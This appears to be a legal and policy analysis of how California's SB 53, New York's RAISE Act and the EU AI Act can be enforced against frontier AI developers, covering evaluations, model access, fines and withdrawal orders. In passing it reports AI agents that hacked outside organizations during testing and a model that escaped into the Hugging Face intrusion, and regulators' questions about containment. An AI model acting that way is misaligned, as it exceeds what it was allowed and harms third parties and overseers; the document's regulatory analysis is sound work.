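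She also has a source that does not depend on the DFS office. In September her office publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know about dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reports. An engineer at the hypothetical company could use it to tell her about the missing monitoring before the quarterly summary was due.

### The EU's requests and evaluations

In the EU, the AI Office would already have the developer's updated model report and wouldn't need another agency's help to follow up. It would probably start with one of its technical compliance dialogues. If that did not resolve its concerns, it could turn to its formal powers, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks it is hard to predict how the AI Office will use them.

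The first of those powers comes from Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission require a provider to hand over documents and information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists technical documentation, summaries of training data and model reports among the material covered. The Commission can also request additional information it needs to assess compliance, which in the hypothetical case would include the monitoring logs. It must tell the provider the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants and the deadline.

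Article 92 goes further and lets the AI Office evaluate the model, though it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office can do this if the information obtained under Article 91 was not enough to judge whether the provider complied, or if it needs to investigate systemic risk. On the second ground, it could test the hypothetical model simply because the model can break into well-defended networks, even if the provider had kept every promise. Neither California nor New York can open an investigation into a model's abilities in this way.

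The second ground applies especially after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Commission appoints. The panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The AI Office doesn't have to act on an alert, but alerts let outside experts put a concern on record in a form that the office would find hard to ignore. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office if they think the model's provider is breaking the rules.

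Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue to learn about the provider's internal testing and safeguards. This is more formal than a compliance dialogue. The Commission has five years from an offense to impose a fine, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, as does a request for information or access.

That rule comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, which sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines. It confirms that the Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. A provider may therefore have to provide documents and model access before anyone has formally accused it of anything, much as in California under *Brovelli*.

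### Access to the model

The AI Act itself mentions access through interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The regulation lists what else the Commission may request but does not define the terms, so the right-hand column gives their usual technical meaning.

| Access the Commission may request | What it would let an evaluator do |
|---|---|
| Application programming interface (API) | Send the model prompts and read its answers, as a paying customer does |
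| Internal access | Use the versions and tools that staff use, possibly without the safeguards on the public product |
| Source code | Read the software around the model, including its filters |
| Model weights | Run or retrain a copy of the model and study its inner workings |
| Hosting infrastructure | See how the provider runs the model, including whether monitoring is on |
| System state during use | Inspect and change what the model is working with in the middle of a task |

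The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. This access matters because a public interface can hide the capabilities that worry officials. A commercial model will usually refuse a customer's request to attack a network, but that refusal reveals little about what the model could do without its filters. OpenAI had switched off such filters for the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

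The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. It can set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot comply by offering an interface too slow for serious testing. The regulation also bans technical or other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

A provider can still resist a broad request. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen may struggle to justify obtaining its weights. A provider could also argue that the regulation goes beyond the Act by listing weights, which the Act doesn't name. The Act's phrase about other technical means seems wide enough to cover them, but a company whose weights are its most valuable property would have reason to litigate the point.

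Companies normally log what users do with their models. During an evaluation, the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn what they suspected. It might also train the next version to do well on those questions, which would make the test useless for checking whether a fix had worked.

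Turning off logging under this clause would make it harder for the provider to detect misuse of the access by an evaluator, or by a hacker who had broken into the evaluator's account. To address this, the regulation puts security duties on the people who do the testing.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run evaluations for it. It chooses them through an open call, from a standing list created through such a call, or under its ordinary procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which should be the fastest way to start a test.

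The Commission judges an expert's independence partly by whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider. It also considers the expert's earlier evaluation work for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider under investigation or another provider over at least the previous twelve months. Each expert must declare their interests, commit to confidentiality and maintain appropriate security.

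The rule on contracts could exclude many of the best candidates if the Commission applied it strictly. Much of the world's experience in testing frontier models belongs to people who have worked for the companies that make them or alongside their safety teams. The regulation does not ban these ties outright, and the Commission only has to take them into account. The Commission will probably have to accept some of them or settle for less experienced evaluators.

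Providers can object to an expert in writing but have no veto. An objection can lead the Commission to end an appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. The Commission may also dismiss an expert if a change in their circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to keep information safe.

Neither the Act nor the regulation appears to require the Commission to announce an information request or an evaluation, so a provider could have been subject to either since 2 August without the public knowing. One contact on record is OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office expected its compliance dialogues to continue after 2 August and perhaps intensify.

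In May, Christoph said the AI Office could begin by sending Article 91 requests to every company that signed the Code of Practice, asking how each was meeting its commitments. This would expose gaps early. Alternatively, it could wait for something to go wrong. He expected companies outside the Code, such as Meta, to receive more requests and have to explain themselves in more detail.

His best evidence for how the Commission behaves is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. None of them paid a fine in the first year. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, investigations should be visible well before any penalty.

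### Staff and technical skill

Christoph doubts that the AI Office can move as quickly. The officials who enforced the Digital Services Act had a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases, whereas the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small. He cites a report in which the European think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That target is four years away, and models are changing much faster than that.

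Outside experts can make up part of the shortfall, but Christoph thinks qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer. The AI Office's workload may also grow. The May version of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave the office sole supervision of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and of those built into very large platforms. The EU has since adopted the package.

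Christoph, however, counts central enforcement as an advantage. The EU enforces its data protection law through 27 national systems, and some national regulators have been criticized for limited resources and inconsistent decisions. Providers of general-purpose models, by contrast, face one enforcer, so even a small team can build expertise on the few companies that matter.

New York is starting with almost no staff. The DFS office's first full-time hire, announced in September, was its deputy director, Marc Gilman. Spangler reports that he had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. His background suits checking whether documents are complete, which will take up much of the office's time, but the office would need other people to judge whether a developer's tests were any good.

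Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the Attorney General's new unit. According to EconoTimes, the unit will also enforce other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals, so it will spend only part of its time on the RAISE Act.

Optimism about New York rests on the department's record. DWT points out that it has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. But the department built that record on banks, insurers and other firms that it already licensed and examined, so the comparison is imperfect. The funding is more clearly favorable, because large developers must cover the office's running costs, which lets it expand without competing for as much of the state budget.

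SB 53 has no equivalent levy and sets no budget or staffing level for OES or the California Department of Justice. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) scores the law two out of five for accountability, partly because accountability requires institutions that can investigate reported concerns and trace harm to particular decisions and people. This criticism of the statute is fair, but it leaves out the Attorney General's older powers, which he has already used to subpoena OpenAI.

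Ziosi and colleagues, who defend California's design, accept that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The career moves listed in their report illustrate how hard that may be. Michael Chen, a member of the writing group, now works at OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another member, who also helped lead the Governor's working group, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is now at OpenAI.

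## How large the penalties can be

California, New York and the EU set very different maximum penalties. Under SB 53, a California court can order a developer to pay up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (its total sales) in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

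In both states, a judge sets the penalty once the Attorney General has sued. California's SB 53 bases the amount on "the severity of the violation", and New York's S. 8828 also ties it to severity. Neither law defines severity, though a judge could reasonably consider how much danger the violation created and whether managers knew about it. The developer's revenue doesn't affect the maximum penalty in either state. If the two sides settle, they negotiate the amount, with the maximum as a reference point.

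New York's DFS office can impose smaller penalties without going to court. It can charge $1,000 a day for registration failures, which would take almost three years to reach $1 million. If a developer hasn't paid its share of the office's costs, the office can also charge it "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean the unpaid bill itself, with nothing extra for paying late, or a penalty that doubles the bill. The office's charges are in addition to anything the Attorney General wins.

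SB 53's penalty cap applies only to violations of SB 53. California is seeking penalties from OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

### How the state ceilings fell

SB 1047, California's vetoed first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have penalized developers whose models caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first offense, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, about the least the bill covered, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. New York's legislators put the same dollar limits in the RAISE Act a year later.

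SB 53 originally left its penalties blank. In July 2025 the bill's author agreed to add three tiers, which appear in *SB 53*, an analysis of the draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The tiers depended on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. By September lawmakers had replaced the tiers with a single maximum penalty.

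| Violation by a large developer | Maximum in the July 2025 draft | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no serious danger (for example, publishing a report late) | $10,000, with no penalty for a first violation fixed within 30 days of the Attorney General's notice | $1 million |
| Knowing but no serious danger, or unknowing with serious danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with serious danger | $1 million for the first, $10 million for each later one | $1 million |

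The same committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), accurately lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million applied only to a developer that knowingly created a grave danger more than once. The maximum for an innocent paperwork mistake rose a hundredfold, from $10,000 to $1 million. A judge should still set a much lower sum for a minor violation, because the amount depends on severity, but SB 53 no longer guarantees this.

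According to the September analysis, lawmakers made the cut, along with other changes, "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill. Three other industry associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it further. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

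After the cut, the last three groups still objected that a developer could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They had a point, since the July draft had protected first-time offenders against this kind of fine. Legislators later dropped that protection, though they also lowered the maximum penalty for the worst conduct. Anthropic supported the bill and listed its monetary penalties for developers that break their published commitments among its merits.

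In New York, Governor Hochul pushed the maximum penalties down. The version of the law she signed in December 2025, which the legal database Counsel Stack carries as New York General Business Law *§ 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), Hochul pressed for much lower sums during the negotiations, while technology companies lobbied hard for a milder law. The companies also tried and failed to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to as much as 15 days, which would have matched California's.

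New York's original, higher penalties were unlikely to matter because lawmakers had already promised to lower them, according to the National Law Review. Morrison Foerster notes that the change brought New York's penalties closer to California's. The two states' penalties are now the same for a first violation, but New York can still seek three times as much for each later one.

### One violation or many?

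Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, told his colleagues that the bill set a penalty of "$1 million per violation", according to CalMatters. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines a violation, so a developer that files an incident report 30 days late may have committed one violation or 30. No court appears to have decided the question under either law.

Both laws punish a large developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", which suggests a low count of one violation per document. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, so releasing three models without reports would be three violations. But a developer writes one framework for all its models, so failing to publish it would be a single violation no matter how many models the framework covers.

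In New York, an incident involving two models also seems to require only one report, because a developer must report any incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models".

New York's text also weighs against counting each day separately. The registration clause sets a daily penalty, but the clause that lets the Attorney General sue does not mention days. A court would probably conclude that the legislature chose not to set a daily penalty for late incident reports. The high maximum is another reason not to count by the day. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1508*, part of a law on social media platforms, allows up to $5,000 per violation, which makes sense if a company commits many small violations. Multiplying $1 million or $3 million by every day or every user could produce a penalty far out of proportion to a late report.

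California's text is less helpful because SB 53 has no daily penalty to compare. Under the July draft, a late document was a violation until the developer published it, but the size of the penalty did not depend on how many days that took. Lawmakers deleted that passage, so a court may give it little weight.

California courts have allowed larger counts of violations under the state's consumer protection statutes. In 1973 the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard false statements from Jayhill, a door-to-door encyclopedia seller, however many false statements that person heard. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld penalties of about $6.8 million against the online retailer Overstock.com for misleading price comparisons. The trial judge had counted the violations by the day, although the statutes did not set a daily penalty.

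These cases would help the Attorney General argue for a larger count, but they involved maximum penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a developer published a false statement about catastrophic risk and 1,000 people read it, the Jayhill method would allow a penalty of up to $1 billion under SB 53. A judge would probably avoid that result by counting the statement once. The US and California constitutions also prohibit excessive fines.

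Breaches of a developer's own framework are the hardest violations to count. For the hypothetical developer that ran its model for three weeks without the monitoring it had promised, a court could find one violation or 21 daily violations. The maximum penalty in California would be $1 million for one violation and $21 million for 21. In New York it would be $1 million or $61 million, because each violation after the first carries a penalty of up to $3 million.

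The Midas Project's September allegation against OpenAI raises the same difficulty without any question of days. The group alleges that OpenAI released three models without assigning the risk tiers that its framework required in four categories. A court that agreed could find:

- one violation, because OpenAI had one framework and did not follow it, for a maximum of $1 million;
- three violations, one for each release, for a maximum of $3 million; or
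- twelve violations, one for each missing tier, for a maximum of $12 million.

Three violations seems the most natural count, because OpenAI would have had to comply again with each release. But the statute's wording, "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", could support one or twelve almost as easily.

New York's RAISE Act also leaves unclear whether a violation is "subsequent" whenever it follows another one, or only if a court has already penalized the developer for the earlier one. For ten violations in a single lawsuit, the maximum penalty is $28 million under the first reading and $10 million under the second. The first reading fits the wording better, since the statute refers to a subsequent violation, not a subsequent judgment. But a developer would argue that the higher maximum exists to punish companies that ignored a warning.

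### How the Commission reaches a fine

The EU largely avoids the problem of counting days. Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, the size of a fine depends partly on how long the infringement lasted. A provider that files a report 30 days late should therefore pay more than one that files a day late, but the maximum fine is the same for both.

Article 101 and the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 set out the procedure. It begins when the Commission opens proceedings against a provider, by which time it may already have much of the evidence. The Commission both brings the case and decides it, until the case reaches a court.

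If the Commission still suspects an infringement, it sends the provider its preliminary findings, a written statement of the suspected breaches. Only then can the provider ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full documents, on condition that they don't pass them on to the provider.

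The provider has at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, excluding supporting evidence in annexes. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. It can set a longer deadline at the start, or extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires. The regulation provides only for written replies, so an oral hearing is not guaranteed.

Three weeks is a short time to answer a case that could cost a provider hundreds of millions of euros, especially if the evidence consists of technical logs. However, the provider will often expect the case, because the Commission will probably have asked it for documents and held a dialogue with it first.

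After reading the reply, the Commission can close the case or impose a fine. If the case began with a complaint from a company that builds products on the model, the Commission must hear that company's views before closing the case. The Commission may reopen a closed case if, for example, it relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

The Commission sets any fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The fine must be proportionate, but also large enough to be "dissuasive". Article 101 has no formula or starting percentage, so the first few decisions will show how large an ordinary fine is.

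The Commission must also consider commitments that the provider made under a code of practice. Signing the Code and following it will presumably reduce a fine, but the text doesn't guarantee this, and the Commission could take a harsher view of a provider that signed the Code and then ignored it.

Article 101 also covers how the Commission should set "the fine or periodic penalty payment", the latter being a sum that builds up until a company complies. But no provision in the article gives the Commission power to impose periodic payments or sets their size. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to hand over documents, up to the usual ceiling, but until the discrepancy is resolved it may have no power to impose a daily charge.

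A provider can challenge its fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount and can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can impose a fine without going to court first, whereas a developer pays nothing under the state laws until it settles or a judge rules against it.

### How long enforcers have

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and if an infringement continues, that period begins only when the infringement stops. Requesting documents or opening proceedings restarts the period. The regulation sets an outer limit of ten years, not counting time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

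Suppose the hypothetical developer resumed its monitoring on 30 September 2026. The Commission would have until the end of September 2031 to fine it. If officials requested the monitoring logs in September 2028, the deadline would move to September 2033. Further requests could extend it again, but not past September 2036 unless the case went to court. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can restart too.

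Neither state law sets its own deadline for suing, so general rules probably apply. Section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure gives the state one year to sue for a statutory penalty. New York's equivalent rule allows three years.

A one-year limit could matter a lot for confidential filings, because OES might take months to notice a problem in one. California's Attorney General may be unable to seek an SB 53 penalty for a violation more than a year old, even though the developer must still have the unredacted documents. The Attorney General could argue that a missing document is a continuing violation, or sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows four years. The Midas Project made its first allegation, about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. If the one-year limit applies, the deadline to sue over that release under SB 53 will be around February 2027.

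### One developer under all three laws

The table shows the highest possible penalty under each law for a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover that commits ten violations of each, assuming that the New York violations all count in sequence and that the Commission imposes a single fine. A dollar is treated as equal to a euro. Actual exchange rates would change the American percentages slightly but not the comparison.

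| Law | Ceiling for one violation | Ceiling for ten violations | Ten violations as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $10 million | 0.05% |
| New York | $1 million | $28 million | 0.14% |
| EU | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The EU's ceiling is 60 times California's and about 21 times New York's. The California maximum is 0.05% of turnover, or about four and a half hours of the company's sales. For a single violation, each state's ceiling is 0.005% of turnover, or less than half an hour of sales.

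The gap depends heavily on how a court counts violations, a term neither state defined. If each of the ten violations were a report filed 60 days late, and a California judge counted every day separately, the developer would have committed 600 violations and could owe $600 million, equal to the EU maximum. New York's maximum on the same count would be almost $1.8 billion. Both outcomes are unlikely.

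The EU total could also rise if the Commission fined each breach separately. In cartel cases, the EU's courts have allowed it to impose a separate fine for each distinct infringement, each with its own ceiling. If the Commission applied that approach to ten unrelated breaches of the AI Act, the theoretical maximum would be €6 billion, or 30% of turnover, though the requirement of proportionality makes such a result very improbable. Article 101 also does not specify whether the provider's turnover includes that of its parent company. For a model developer inside a much larger group, the answer could change the ceiling by billions of euros.

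Article 101 caps fines at €15 million for providers with annual turnover below €500 million and at 3% of turnover for larger ones. It has no lower cap for start-ups, so a provider with €100 million in turnover could in theory be fined 15% of its annual sales, although the Commission would have to show that such a fine was proportionate.

In California and New York, the same company would be too small to face any penalty under the frontier AI laws.

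| Annual turnover | California, ten violations | New York, ten violations | EU ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | None | None | €15 million (15%) |
| €600 million | $10 million (1.7%) | $28 million (4.7%) | €18 million (3%) |
| €20 billion | $10 million (0.05%) | $28 million (0.14%) | €600 million (3%) |

New York's penalties can therefore be higher than the EU's for developers just above the revenue threshold. For ten violations, New York's ceiling of $28 million exceeds the EU's for any company with less than about €930 million in turnover. Above that, the EU's ceiling is higher because it rises with turnover.

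## Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can ask a provider to change a model or take it off the market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give officials no such power, so a state attorney general who wanted to stop a model would have to rely on older, more general laws.

### The EU's three measures

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate".

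| Measure | Further condition in the text |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| Steps to mitigate a risk | An evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
| Restricting supply of the model, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

Articles 53 and 54 mostly set administrative duties, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative inside it. The safety duties for the most capable models are in Article 55, which the compliance measure does not cover.

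This affects the hypothetical developer that ran its model without the promised monitoring. If the monitoring were still off, the Commission apparently couldn't just ask the developer to comply with Article 55. It could evaluate the model and then request mitigation, restrict the model, or open proceedings for a fine.

The Commission can require mitigation only after an evaluation, so an alarming model report is not enough by itself. But the Commission doesn't have to wait for harm, because the Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, among other things, that can spread at scale. The Act doesn't specify how much evidence makes a concern "substantiated".

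Article 93 attaches the fewest conditions to its most drastic measure, withdrawal. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate a model or try a milder measure before requesting its withdrawal. A provider contesting a withdrawal would instead rely on proportionality, the general principle of EU law that an authority should not impose a heavier burden than it needs to. The Commission would probably have to explain why new safeguards were not enough.

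The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it also gets back or disables what customers already have. The Act does not define restriction, which could presumably mean limiting a model to vetted customers, such as security firms.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that refuses risks a fine. The Commission cannot switch off the model itself. A very rich provider might pay the fine and carry on, especially since the Commission may have no power to add a daily penalty.

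The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission makes a request. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* applies the procedural rights in the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on product inspections. That law gives a company at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, except in urgent cases.

### Ending a case with commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the model has systemic risk, the provider can use this dialogue to offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

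The hypothetical developer might commit to monitoring all internal use and to letting an outside expert check its logs. The Commission would get a remedy sooner than by fining the developer and defending the fine in court. The developer would avoid a forced withdrawal and perhaps a public finding that it broke the law. Christoph compares the procedure to EU competition law, in which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behavior, without a formal finding of infringement. He warns that vague assurances in the first few cases would suggest to other providers that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

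The AI Act is less clear about broken commitments. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if a provider doesn't respect its commitments or if the measures the Commission requested don't work. But the list of finable conduct in Article 101 of the Act doesn't mention breaking a binding commitment. EU competition law does allow fines for this, and in 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to offer users a choice of web browser as it had promised. To impose a fine under the AI Act, the Commission might have to show that the provider's conduct also infringed one of the Act's duties.

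### Urgent orders before a case opens

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission issue urgent orders, called interim measures, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The article has applied since the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can issue a range of orders, including one that keeps the model off the market. It must first show urgency, caused by a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also make a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning that the evidence initially points to a breach, before a full investigation.

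In the hypothetical case, the Commission would have a fair argument for an interim order while the monitoring was off, because the model could break into well-defended networks. Once the developer had turned the monitoring back on, the Commission would find it much harder to show urgency.

CCIA Europe (2026), the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, disputes whether the Commission may give itself this power. In April it asked the Commission to delete Article 5(3) from the draft. It argued that the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers missing from the law it implements. It added that suspending a model could disrupt many products built on it.

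Two points that CCIA Europe did not mention also support this argument. The regulation cites as its legal basis Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let the Commission set detailed rules for evaluating models and for conducting proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order made before any such proceedings open is hard to describe as part of them. EU legislators also wrote interim measures into the main text of the Digital Services Act, which suggests that they would have done the same in the AI Act had they wanted them there.

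In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) defended the power on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He relied on the precautionary principle in EU law, which lets authorities act before a danger is scientifically certain, and argued that a fault in one model can quickly reach many companies and users. These are good reasons to have the power, but they don't show that the legislators granted it.

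A better legal reply is that Article 93 already lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal without first opening proceedings for a fine, so Article 5(3) arguably only sets conditions for doing this urgently. But Article 93 allows the Commission to make requests, while Article 5(3) allows it to issue orders. The dispute seems close enough that a provider facing an interim ban would almost certainly sue. The Commission would have a stronger legal case if it also based an urgent withdrawal on Article 93.

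CCIA Europe also complained that providers would have no right to be heard before an interim order. This objection is weaker because, under the Market Surveillance Regulation, an authority that acts urgently without hearing a company must hear it as soon as possible afterward and promptly review the decision.

The Commission kept Article 5(3) in the final regulation. It partly accommodated another of CCIA Europe's complaints by raising the minimum time to answer preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

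It didn't adopt Uuk's two suggestions either. He wanted the text to confirm that interim measures cover models already on sale. They probably do, because the Act defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use, which continues for as long as customers can use it. He also proposed allowing interim measures after proceedings open. As written, the Commission can't issue new ones after that point, which could tempt it to delay opening a case. The regulation also doesn't specify how long an interim order lasts or whether it stays in force after proceedings open.

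### What withdrawal can achieve

A withdrawal order works best on a model that runs only on its provider's servers, because the provider can block European accounts within hours and has no copies to recall from customers. But the order covers only supply to the EU market. If the provider kept selling the model in Brazil, someone there could still use it to attack a hospital in Belgium. Europeans could also disguise their location to keep using it. The provider might withdraw the model worldwide, but Article 93 doesn't clearly let the Commission demand that.

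Withdrawal would also affect businesses that had done nothing wrong. A company that had built its customer service on the model would need a replacement, perhaps overnight. The Commission therefore has a reason to prefer a restriction, such as removing the model's access to hacking tools, if that would reduce the danger enough.

Published weights are much harder to control. The provider can delete its download page, but people who have already downloaded the model can still run it, modify it and share copies. Article 93 is directed at the model's provider, so the Commission couldn't use it to pursue every website or hobbyist with a copy. CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be "technically unworkable" for open-source models. That is largely true after publication, when an order might only stop the provider from releasing updates.

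An order would therefore have to come before publication, when the Commission's legal position is weakest. Most of a provider's duties begin when it puts the model on the market, so before then there may be no infringement to base an interim order on. One exception is the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks that a model has reached, or will reach, the systemic-risk threshold. A provider that hid a powerful model until the day of release might already have broken that rule.

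### Models that never leave the company

Withdrawal has little meaning for a model that only its developer uses, because the model isn't on the market. The AI Act may not apply to such a model, since Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

The Hugging Face intrusion has turned the Act's exemption for development and testing into a live dispute. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission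 would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

Scannell's reading of Article 2(8) is the plainer one, since the article's test is whether the developer has released the model, not what the model does. The official's reading has some support in a recital of the Act, which suggests that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission also has a simpler argument when a company tests a version of a model it already sells in Europe, because the duties for that model have already begun.

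Research and testing also differ from routine internal use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, argues in *All Governances Papers* that the Act can apply once a developer starts using an AI system inside the company, even if it never sells the system. On this view, Article 2(8) covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external.

The argument that EU law covers AI used only inside a company is stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the law as covering anyone who puts a system into service in the EU, but mentions models only when someone places them on the EU market. The Article 93 measures apply to providers of models, so they may not apply to a model that a San Francisco company keeps in-house.

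Even if the Commission won that dispute, it could not usefully withdraw such a model. It would instead have to evaluate the model and then request mitigation, such as better containment or constant monitoring.

### No EU order so far

The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model, or ordered interim measures, between 2 August and early December 2026. It has used only the lowest of its formal powers, the information request. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

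According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that the first requests to the most advanced developers covered, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

The Commission was still gathering information in late November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter to EU leaders, three research and policy organizations asked for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported the letter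 (Uuk, 2026).

The European Commission has said it will use its formal powers only when dialogue fails, so four months without an order is not surprising. It will be more useful to see whether the Commission requests specific safeguards after reading the companies' answers.

### What the state AI laws allow

SB 53's only remedy for a developer's safety violations is a civil penalty. The law does not authorize the Attorney General, OES or a judge to halt a model. Its provisions for court orders protect employees from retaliation.

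New York's final RAISE Act appears to have the same limit. The DFS office's rulemaking power doesn't change this, because it lets the office demand information but not ban a model.

Law-firm summaries give different impressions of how New York's law can be enforced. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists civil penalties and injunctive relief, meaning a court order to do something or stop doing it. Davis Polk's account of the amended act describes failures that lead to penalties. The summaries probably differ because Kilpatrick's covers the December 2025 version, before the March amendment. Kilpatrick also listed annual independent audits, but cautioned that these might not survive.

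### The power that SB 1047 would have created

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down fully. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model, or using it for most purposes, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction as well as penalties.

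The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so, like an EU withdrawal, it did not reach copies of published weights held by others. The ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation. OpenAI's test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion might have been exempt, but OpenAI would still have needed a way to shut the models down.

The industry opposed the bill, and Pho recalls that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, which was unusual for a state bill. In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not object to safety rules in principle.

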